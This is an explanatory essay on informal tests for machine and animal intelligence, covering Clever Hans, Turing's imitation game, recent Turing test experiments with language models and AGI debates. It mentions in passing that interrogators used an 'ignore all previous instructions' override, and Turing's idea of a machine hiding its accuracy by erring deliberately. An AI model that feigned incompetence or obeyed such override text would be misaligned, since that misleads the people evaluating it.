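# Informal tests for "real" intelligence and why they often fail to specify a test

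## What a test for intelligence must state, shown by the horse Clever Hans

No definition of intelligence is generally accepted. One collection contains more than seventy proposals, and most combine the same few parts: learning, reasoning, solving problems, reaching goals and coping with the unfamiliar. People still attribute intelligence to children, crows and chess programs. They often take it back, granting that an animal or a machine did something clever but denying that it is really intelligent.

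People mostly use informal criteria to decide whether something is really intelligent. They may require it to converse like a person, create something new, truly understand, make no absurd mistakes, or be alive. A folk test is any informal criterion of this kind, including those used by professors of computer science.

Experts disagree about whether large language models are intelligent. These are the neural networks behind today's chatbots, which engineers train to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) compares four views. A team that examined GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, thought one could reasonably view it as an early and incomplete artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as versatile as a person. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that today's models are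 intelligent, understand language and can have experiences as humans do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has ranked current AI below a household cat because it plans and reasons poorly and does not understand the world. The fourth view is that there is little reason to expect intelligence from oversized models that developers have trained against one benchmark after another. Nguyen argues that these people disagree because they use the word "intelligence" for different things, namely performance, behaviour, reasoning and efficiency.

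Views varied just as widely in May 2026, when The Decoder reported three more in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, thought AGI was possible within five years. LeCun said that current language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence appears when you solve new problems without any prior training. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs. All three could be right, because Hassabis was making a forecast, LeCun was applying a criterion about novelty, and Vinyals was using a different criterion from the one he would probably have used seven years earlier.

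### From a folk test to a well-defined one

WBUR's *Brainwaves* (2026), an American radio series about the brain, asked listeners what an AI would have to do to convince them that it thinks as humans think. A listener in Ohio suggested asking the machine for a funny, original joke. He took the idea from the 1966 science fiction novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which a character first suspects that a computer has become conscious when it writes jokes. The presenter typed the request into the chatbot Claude on air.

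In *The Mimicry Trap*, a 2026 essay on how people explain away unexpected performances, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro sets three constraints on anyone who doubts that a machine is intelligent. The doubter's criterion must be operational, meaning that someone could run it and measure the outcome. It must be consistent, so that the same result would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. And the doubter must specify it in advance and commit to changing the verdict if the machine meets it. The list should also include a pass mark, since one can measure an outcome carefully without saying how much of it is enough. A well-defined test states what to do, what result counts as a pass and to whom it applies, before anyone knows the result.

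The joke test has only a rough procedure. It doesn't specify who has to laugh, at how many jokes out of ten, or whether "original" means that nobody ever printed the joke or only that the presenter had not heard it. Plenty of intelligent people cannot write a funny joke on request, and nobody concludes that they do not think. But the test is easy to repair. One could collect fifty jokes from the machine and fifty from adult amateurs, search for earlier appearances of each, ask strangers to rate them all without knowing the source, and announce beforehand that the machine passes if its average rating at least matches the amateurs' average. People might still deny that joke-writing has much to do with thought, but they would know whether the machine had passed.

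Fixing the criterion in advance is fairer to both sides, because criteria can also shift in a machine's favour. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world when it became clear that machines would go on struggling to handle physical objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do sitting at a computer. A robot's inability to fold laundry would count against it only under the older definition.

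### Vague, unfalsifiable, or precise and wrong

A criterion is vague when people who accept it can disagree about whether a given result passes. The joke test is vague, and so is LeCun's criterion as he stated it. He did not specify how different a problem must be from earlier ones to count as new, and every adult human comes to a problem with prior training of some kind. Neither objection refutes LeCun. A vague criterion can be made precise, usually by the person who proposed it, without that person having to change their beliefs.

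An unfalsifiable criterion is compatible with every possible observation, so no evidence could count against the verdict. Bai Tongdong, a philosopher at Fudan University, comes close to one in City News Service's *Who Defines Reality*. He proposes a "Mencian test", named after the Confucian philosopher Mencius, in which an AI would have to recognise suffering and respond with compassion. Bai then asks whether even a perfect response would demonstrate moral intelligence or merely a convincing simulation, and he leaves the question open. But anyone who answers "simulation" has ruled out every response the machine could give, so the test cannot change their verdict. Gilestro exposes this problem by asking sceptics to imagine several more years of improvement at the recent pace and then name the point at which they would concede. Some sceptics can name one. A sceptic who cannot may still be right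 about machines, but no experiment supports that position, because no result could have counted against it.

Other criteria are precise but measure the wrong thing. Psychologists discuss this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay on the blog Notes from the Circus, gives two examples. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defended the new intelligence tests by provisionally defining intelligence as the capacity to do well in them: "Intelligence is what the tests test." Examiners could score the tests, but nobody could say what quality the scores measured. The second example is a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft which, according to documents that The Information reported, treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant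 could apply that criterion, but profits rise and fall with demand even when the system stays the same. Researchers have also proposed formal definitions that come closer to describing intelligence, but those have problems too.

### The horse that did sums

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten spent four years teaching a horse, Hans, in the courtyard behind his apartment building. He used a blackboard and a counting frame, as he had with his human pupils. On 12 August 1904, Hans performed for two hours before the Prussian minister of culture, and the next day a newspaper called him the eighth wonder of the world, according to *Der Kluge Hans*, a Berliner Zeitung review of a recent book on the case.

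Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) lists the feats observers had reported. Asked to add two fifths and a half, Hans tapped 9 and then 10. He gave the factors of 28, told the time to the minute, worked out dates, spelled German words using a numbered table of letters, and indicated which note to remove from a discord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. The excitement rested on a simple folk test, that whatever can do sums can think, and Hans appeared to have passed it.

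Many people suspected a circus trick. One author attributed Hans's answers to mechanical memory and called him a "four-legged computing machine". On this view, the horse could know a great deal without being intelligent. Others explained the answers by smell, magnetism, or thought-waves from von Osten's brain.

The horse's admirers had an explanation for every failure. They said Hans was stubborn and would get an easy question wrong on purpose. Some of his wrong answers later turned out to be right. And if the questioner did not know the answer himself, they said, Hans was sensitive enough to notice, and would lose respect for him and start playing about. These explanations made the claim that Hans could calculate unfalsifiable, because his admirers counted correct answers as evidence for it but never counted wrong answers against it.

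In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse to find out whether anyone was deliberately helping him. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf describes the group, later called the Hans Commission, as a sort of court of honour for men whom the public had accused of fraud. The commission reported that it had found no tricks and had also ruled out unintentional signals of the kinds then familiar. Many readers took this to mean that a scientific body had certified a thinking horse. But the commission's procedure could not have settled whether Hans could think, because even if nobody was cheating, he might have been responding to something nobody had noticed rather than calculating.

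Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst took up the second possibility, that the people who questioned Hans were giving him a signal without knowing it. Stumpf suspected a faint whisper, since he could not believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager had missed. Both explanations usually predict that Hans will tap the correct number. But when nobody present knows the answer, a horse that calculates should still get it right, while one that depends on his questioner should fail. Under Pfungst's decision rule, if Hans answered correctly in those conditions, the examination would be over and von Osten would have been right in all he claimed. If Hans failed, he was relying on some outside stimulus, and the next job was to find it.

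The trials took place mostly in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. To test reading, the experimenters held up a card with a numeral that only Hans could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer. This ruled out tiredness or a bad mood as an excuse, because a tired horse would fail at both.

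| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In one run, von Osten asked the questions himself. When he didn't know the number, Hans tapped 14 times for an 8 and 17 times for a 10. Each time, Hans answered correctly once von Osten had learned the number and asked again.

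Hans's four correct answers to 14 questions about the calendar were only apparent exceptions. His groom was standing by during those trials and testified that he knew the dates. When Pfungst asked about more remote dates, neither the groom nor the horse could answer.

Unlike most folk tests, this one could have gone the other way. Nothing in the set-up prevented Hans from tapping the right total, and 42 correct answers out of 49 cards would have strongly supported von Osten's claims. The test was not flawless by modern standards, because Pfungst's account of his rule appeared after the trials and the rule contains no percentage. He therefore had to judge afterwards that the few correct answers were luck. With scores of 98% and 8%, it is hard to see what pass mark would have changed the verdict, though scores of 60% and 40% would have been open to dispute.

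### Finding the signal

To find out what help Hans needed, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and had the questioner stand to one side. Hans got 6% right (two answers) in the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% in the 56 where he could. Sources often attach these figures to a different experiment. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for instance, gives 89% and 6% as the scores when von Osten did and did not know the answer.

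An earlier round with smaller blinders could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. Hans kept straining to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials the observers could not tell whether he had succeeded. He answered correctly in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted such doubtful cases as trials in which the horse could not see. Counted this way, Hans was right a little over half the time while supposedly unable to see, and one would conclude that he did not need his eyes. Pfungst instead recorded the doubtful trials separately as "undecided" and got bigger blinders.

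Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the expected number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and got 20 taps. He asked for three plus four, waited, and got 14. Lowering the head a little while standing upright started the horse tapping in 29 trials out of 30. Hans responded reliably at up to three and a half metres and not at all beyond four and a half. Von Osten asked many of the questions in that series himself, believing that the experimenters were testing the horse's hearing.

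The trials with blinders also count against telepathy, which the earlier trials could not rule out. A mind-reading horse would also have failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. But he would have had no obvious need to see the questioner's head, and Hans did need to. Telepathy was a serious proposal at the time, and people continued to propose it after Hans. Matyas Moravec's *Horse's hunches changed science* describes a German dog, Rolf, who supposedly did arithmetic with his paw, and whose talents the Russian scientist Vladimir Bekhterev attributed to telepathy from his owner. The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller suggested a cruder check for Rolf, which was to ask why a dog so good at arithmetic never used it elsewhere in his life.

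Carl Georg Schillings, a zoologist who had been one of the horse's chief promoters, stopped believing that Hans could think after the first trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer. Von Osten flew into a rage at Hans when the tests with blinders failed, and seemed to waver that evening. The next day he believed as firmly as ever, and he later forbade further experiments. Other defenders suggested that the experimenters had ruined Hans's ability to think. Stumpf replied that Hans was still performing brilliantly for von Osten in front of large audiences.

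Stumpf went too far in the other direction when he wrote, in his report of December 1904, that the case corroborated the old view that animals, at least up to the hoofed ones, are incapable of conceptual thought. One horse does not support that conclusion. Von Osten had rewarded correct taps with bread and carrots, and Hans could reliably get them by watching the man's head, so he had no reason to learn arithmetic. He learned instead to read a movement that thirteen observers, including a professional horse trainer, had missed. The trials showed that Hans could not do sums, but they did not measure his intelligence.

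The case also shows when an experimenter can test a process criterion, which is a requirement on how a system produces its behaviour, beyond the behaviour itself. People often invoke such a criterion when they object that a language model only predicts the next word. The complaint against Hans was of the same type: he gave the right answers, but by watching people's heads instead of calculating. Experimenters could test this because a horse that watches heads behaves differently from one that calculates when the questioner doesn't know the answer or the horse can't see the questioner's head. If a process criterion implies no such difference in behaviour, even in principle, an experimenter cannot test it.

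### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

Intelligence, understanding and consciousness tend to appear together in these arguments, but a test for one is seldom a test for the others. Gilestro adopts a working definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. This functional definition concerns what a system can do, whatever it is made of. Understanding is harder to define. Nguyen sorts the competing views by whether they require only competent behaviour, the right organisation of internal states, or a connection between words and perception and action in the world. Consciousness concerns subjective experience, or whether the system feels anything. NDTV's *Can AI Become Conscious?*, an explainer from October 2026, notes that researchers have no definitive test for consciousness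 in machines, and that a system can imitate human behaviour without necessarily having inner experience. Gilestro points out that one can coherently call a system intelligent while doubting that it feels anything, as people already do with corporations.

### When only the word is in dispute

A test can't settle some arguments about intelligence, because they are about what to call something rather than what it does. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1984 that the question of whether machines can think is about as relevant as the question of whether submarines can swim. Everyone agrees that a submarine moves through water under its own power, using a propeller instead of strokes. English speakers happen not to call that swimming, but doing so wouldn't change how submarines move.

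In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls such an argument verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression and their argument arises wholly from that disagreement. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, always facing him. The dispute over whether the man goes round the squirrel ends once someone distinguishes two meanings of "going round". He goes round it in the sense of passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

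Definitions are often hard to extract, so Chalmers recommends a method that does without them. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would help settle the original one. If there is such a sentence, the dispute had some substance. Otherwise, it was probably about the word. For example, people who argue over whether a defendant is a murderer will usually still disagree without that word, perhaps about whether he used the knife, whereas those who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree on all the astronomical facts once they stop using "planet".

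The dispute over Hans remains even without the words "think", "calculate" and "intelligent", because von Osten expects correct taps when nobody present knows the number and Pfungst does not. The experts' dispute over language models is partly about words and partly about facts. For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests splitting the word with subscripts, and Nguyen similarly proposes a separate term for each facet of intelligence. If intelligence₁ is good performance over a wide range of tasks, and intelligence₂ is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, LeCun can grant today's models much of the first and still deny them the second. How much of the second they have is a factual question once somebody specifies what counts as new. Splitting the word does not affect Hinton's belief that the models have experiences, because that belief is not about intelligence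 in either sense.

Chalmers offers this as a rule of thumb and says it fails when a word is so basic that the language has no other way to state the disagreement. His example is a language whose only moral term is "good". Barring that word would prevent the parties from stating a moral disagreement, but it wouldn't show that they agree.

A verbal dispute can still matter. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) starts from the natural thought that a philosophical dispute should be declared over once it proves merely verbal. That advice suits the dispute about the squirrel, but not one about a contract, where, as Chalmers observes, the meaning of a word can decide whether someone has kept an agreement. OpenAI and Microsoft needed some definition of AGI because their agreement depended on it, and they chose one that a court could apply.

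## Turing's imitation game and the demand to pass for human

People have proposed conversation as the mark of a real mind for almost four centuries. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that nobody could tell a good enough mechanical ape from a real one, but that "two most certain tests" would expose a mechanical human, in the translation that *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* quotes. The first test was speech. A machine might cry out when touched in a certain place, but it would never arrange words into a sensible reply to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second was breadth. A machine might do several things as well as a person, or better, but it would fail at others because each ability would need its own arrangement of parts, whereas people can apply reason to anything.

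An experimenter could try either test, although Descartes did not say how long to talk to the machine or how many failures would expose it. He was sure that every machine would fail, but one that replied sensibly to everything would have proved him wrong.

### A sonnet written for the right reasons

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, made a harder demand in a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons in June 1949. In *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949), he refused to agree that a machine equals a brain until one could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not by luck in arranging symbols, and also know that it had written it. He added that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused or be charmed by sex. It could only "artificially signal" such feelings, which he called an easy contrivance.

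Anyone can check whether a machine has written a sonnet, but Jefferson's "because" clause also requires the machine to have written it from feeling. This is a process criterion, like the objection that Hans watched heads instead of calculating. Pfungst found a way to test that objection, but Jefferson named no circumstance in which a machine that wrote from feeling would behave differently from one that did not. He had also ruled out the obvious evidence in advance. If the machine complained bitterly about a bad review, he could call the complaint artificial signalling.

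Jefferson had a reason for adding the clause. Crosthwaite (2011), in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*, describes the clockwork figures that European craftsmen built between 1768 and 1844 to write with a pen. One of them, by Henri Maillardet, reached a Philadelphia museum in pieces in 1928. After an engineer repaired it, it produced four drawings and three poems, and signed the last poem, in French, as written by Maillardet's automaton. Its mechanism fixed every stroke in advance, so nobody would call it a poet, even though its signature in a sense named it as the author. Jefferson needed something to separate a poet from a machine like this. He chose felt emotion, which has more to do with consciousness than with intelligence and which he had no way to detect.

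### The rules of the game

The mathematician Alan Turing, who was also at Manchester, argued with Jefferson that October at a seminar on minds and machines. The notes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record Jefferson admitting that the respiratory system is mechanical, but not that the mind is. A year later, Turing (1950) published his reply, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought the question too meaningless to discuss and did not want to settle it by looking at how people commonly use the words, which would amount to an opinion poll.

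In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator sends them typed questions and has to say which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then puts a digital computer in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, and the questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge ("I never could write poetry"), solves a small chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764, giving 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not mention the error there, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would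 otherwise give it away.

A machine can do better in the imitation game by hiding an ability. It can also lose for being unlike a person, however well it thinks. Turing raised this objection himself, noting that a man who tried to pass for a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. He called the objection very strong, and answered only that it doesn't matter if a machine can play the game well. On this account, success is evidence of thought, but failure shows very little, since a crow would also fail, however well it thinks.

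Turing answered Jefferson's demand for a sonnet by pointing out that examiners already play the game without the second witness. They use a viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking the author of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

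The examination lets an examiner observe part of what Jefferson demanded. Maillardet's automaton could not have answered questions about its poems, and neither could a recording of someone reading a sonnet, which is the sort of device Turing thought Jefferson meant by "an easy contrivance". The examination does not reveal whether the candidate felt anything, but Turing had a separate argument for that. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another man thinks is to be that man, and everyone is entitled to believe that he alone thinks. People avoid this argument by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing expected that Jefferson would rather accept the game than doubt that his colleagues think.

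The argument works against Jefferson's standard, which would rule out other people if he applied it consistently, but it does not show that the convention should cover machines. In *Can Machines Think* (1952), the philosopher Wolfe Mays recalled an example from Descartes and John Locke: if a parrot talked and argued like a man, we would still hesitate to say that it consciously thought, though we readily grant a mental life to people with very little intelligence. That hesitation may come from prejudice or from something we know about parrots.

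### What Turing left open

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

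*Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular people, points out that the five minutes and the 70% are part of Turing's prediction, not his criterion. People often treat them as rules of the game. The criterion compares the machine with the man, so applying it as written would first require measuring how often men persuade interrogators that they are women.

Turing specified the typed messages, the three roles, the kind of machine allowed, and the decision the interrogator has to make. He did not say who should judge, apart from the "average interrogator" in his prediction, how long the judge should have, how many games to play, or how closely the machine has to match the man. At one point he has a man take the woman's part, which makes it unclear whether the machine should pass for a woman or for a human being. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) concludes that there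 is no single Turing test, only a family of similar tests. He contrasts a credulous judge, who has a friendly chat, with an incredulous one, who knows the field and probes for weaknesses. A machine could pass with the first judge but not the second, so he would rather know whether a system passes many tests with many judges.

Whether a machine passes depends just as much on the pass mark. *Who are you?* describes an experiment in which judges talked to a single partner and decided whether it was human. They judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games, and actual people in 66%. GPT-4 therefore did far better than the 30% that Turing's prediction implies, roughly matched the 50% expected from a coin toss, and fell well short of the rate for people.

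### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen supplied the missing details in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, and Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games. A typical conversation ran to eight messages, so the interrogator could ask each witness about four questions. Their later journal article, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer version of the test.

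The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts, or written instructions. The plain prompt described the task as a Turing test, instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included recent news and some facts about the study. The persona prompt also instructed the model to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

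The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

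Under the criterion Jones and Bergen registered in advance, a machine passes if interrogators do not pick out the person significantly more often than the 50% they would get by guessing. This is a well-defined test that machines can fail, as both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did among the undergraduates when given the plain prompt.

The criterion has two weaknesses. Inattentive judges will guess, so a machine facing them passes automatically. ELIZA served as a check on this, and judges chose the person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so they can't all have been guessing. The second weakness is that passing gets easier with fewer games. GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won 42% of its 76 games on Prolific, too few for the shortfall from 50% to be statistically significant. The same win rate over 150 games would have counted as a failure. A better criterion would set a margin in advance, for example by requiring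 the data to rule out a win rate below 45%. Neither weakness affects the main result, because GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt scored significantly above 50% in both groups.

Scoring above 50% is odd, because judges who cannot tell two witnesses apart should choose each about half the time. Judges who choose the machine in 73% of games have noticed some difference, and they would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also seem more human than others, so a machine can seem more human than the average person, just as it might write better poetry. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to act like a slangy, introverted nineteen-year-old.

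### What the judges went by

Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked about knowledge or reasoning, the subjects Turing had expected, in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's way of writing (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many wrote that they could just tell. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when the interrogator had noticed a gap in the witness's knowledge, because a witness who did not know something that any AI should know was usually a person.

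These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the game measures intelligence. Judges took GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time when its prompt described a shy young person to play, but only 36% of the time without that description, which would not have helped it solve a problem. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but did no better, and some judges picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person and departs from the judge's idea of an AI. Both ideas change as people get used to chatbots, so a style that persuades judges this year may not work a few years from now.

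Still, a machine needs more than slang to win. It must also give sensible replies to unpredictable questions, which is Descartes's first test, and ELIZA could not do that. The most likely explanation for the numbers is that both witnesses in a typical game could hold a conversation, so interrogators chose between them by style. The poor results with the plain prompt may also reveal a real shortcoming. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. If so, the plain prompt is the better test of intelligence, because it leaves the model to work this out for itself.

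### Other judges, longer games and other media

To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 further games of fifteen minutes each with 205 new Prolific participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The extra time did not let people spot the language models. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. LLaMa had won 65% among Prolific participants in the shorter games, but with so few games the nine-point drop could easily be chance.

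Better judges might identify the person more reliably. Interrogators in the original experiments were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few did so, and Jones and Bergen cannot tell whether the methods themselves helped or skilled interrogators happened to use them. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy. The undergraduates did somewhat better than the Prolific participants, possibly because they could ask a fellow student about campus life. Nobody has yet settled whether experts, or judges with money at stake, could reliably identify the person, and Jones and Bergen propose testing both.

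Researchers in Finland expected their language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that in 36 games, judges gave 17 correct final verdicts, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided, and that the model met the criterion registered beforehand. The result agrees with the American one but adds little evidence, because with only 33 definite verdicts, judges who would be right 60% of the time in the long run would still score this low or lower about one time in five.

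Results vary with the format of the test. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with one partner, either a person or a model. They identified the partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of those against a model. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions where everybody was both judge and witness. Participants still took some models for people, though traces of the human writers remained recognisable. Judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) heard speech and classified about 73% of dialogues correctly. That result does not count against a machine in Turing's game, because he chose typed messages so that voices would not matter, but it shows how much a claim that machines "pass for human" depends on the medium.

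### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, four other researchers at UC San Diego went much further. In a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes their three tiers of evidence, of which the Turing test level is only the lowest, requiring basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The researchers judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would hold machines to a standard that almost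 no human meets.

Much of their case restates Turing's polite convention with better evidence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should treat machines the same way. They also accuse sceptics of responding to each success by predicting that machines will fail at something just beyond it.

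Turing had similarly noticed that sceptics are seldom impressed when someone claims that a machine can do one of the things on their list and describes how, because they think the method "really rather base". The charge of changing the standard is fair against anyone who keeps revising the demand and never names a result that would settle the matter, but not against people who rejected the test before any machine passed it. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s that human judges are too easily fooled for the game to measure intelligence, so someone who discounts GPT-4.5's 73% for that reason has not changed their standard. Chen and colleagues also weaken their own charge when they write that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary, since sceptics can hardly be expected to stand by an arbitrary threshold.

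In a collection of reader replies published by Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues shift the meaning of their central term. They first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics object that language models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues answer that requiring a body reflects a bias towards humans, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. But their definition is based on what humans can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve moving a body. Will Conner similarly objected that the alien example supports "intelligence" where the argument needs "general intelligence". Story and Conner are both right about the wording. Chen and colleagues could fix it by leaving physical tasks out of the definition. That would be the same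 narrowing that Melanie Mitchell observed in earlier definitions of AGI, and it would not change what the models can do.

In Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the inference from behaviour by comparing it to recognising fruit in a shop. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something grew on a tree, but not once you learn that many people have spent a long time making objects that look like fruit and that you may be holding one. He argues that it is likewise reasonable, not biased, to consider that a large team of engineers built the machine, whereas another human has a brain like ours and grew up much as we did.

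This objection is strong against the lowest tier. Developers train language models on text that people wrote, and Jones and Bergen prompted them to pass for human in their game, so a humanlike manner is to be expected whether or not the models are intelligent. The objection is weaker against the expert tier, because a model that solves a new problem in mathematics has solved it, whatever its makers were trying to imitate, whereas an artificial apple can look right without being edible.

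Maudlin would not accept that answer. He holds that no output is enough by itself, because a sufficiently large table of stored replies could in principle produce it without any intelligence. He thinks the machine must also produce its answers in a way appropriately similar to ours. He does not say how similar the process must be, and he grants that we do not understand how we produce our own answers, so nobody could make the comparison at present.

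## Tool-making, chess and mathematics as proofs of intelligence

The charge that sceptics keep changing their standard is easiest to check when somebody wrote the standard down before anything met it. People had written that only humans make tools, that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, and that no machine could originate anything. Chimpanzees, a chess computer and, in 2026, AI models that prove theorems then did what these statements ruled out. Each time, people had to decide whether to change the verdict or the criterion.

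### Chimpanzees that make tools

In the autumn of 1960, at Gombe in what is now Tanzania, Jane Goodall watched a chimpanzee push grass stems into a termite mound, pull them out and eat the termites. The chimpanzees also prepared their tools, for example by trimming a blade of sword-grass. In the Jane Goodall Institute's *How a Woman Changed the Definition of Man* (2016), Goodall recalls that she had been taught since her schooldays to define humans by this ability, as "man the tool-maker". She reported her observations to Louis Leakey, the palaeoanthropologist who sponsored her work. Fragaszy (2007), in *Jane Goodall*, a review of a biography, quotes his reply: "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans."

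Nobody seriously took up the proposal to call chimpanzees human, because ancestry already settles which living animals are human. Researchers wanted the tool-making criterion for fossils, where ancestry is in question. *Man (sic) the skilled tool maker* (take10charles, 2022) reproduces a note by Kenneth Oakley of the British Museum, who had done most to establish the criterion. Oakley starts from the anatomist Wilfrid Le Gros Clark, who expected in 1949 that the line between man and ape would have to rest on speech and tool-making. Fossil skulls give no reliable sign of speech, so Oakley was left with tools. Tool-making was a proxy for being human, so if chimpanzees also met the criterion, it needed revising.

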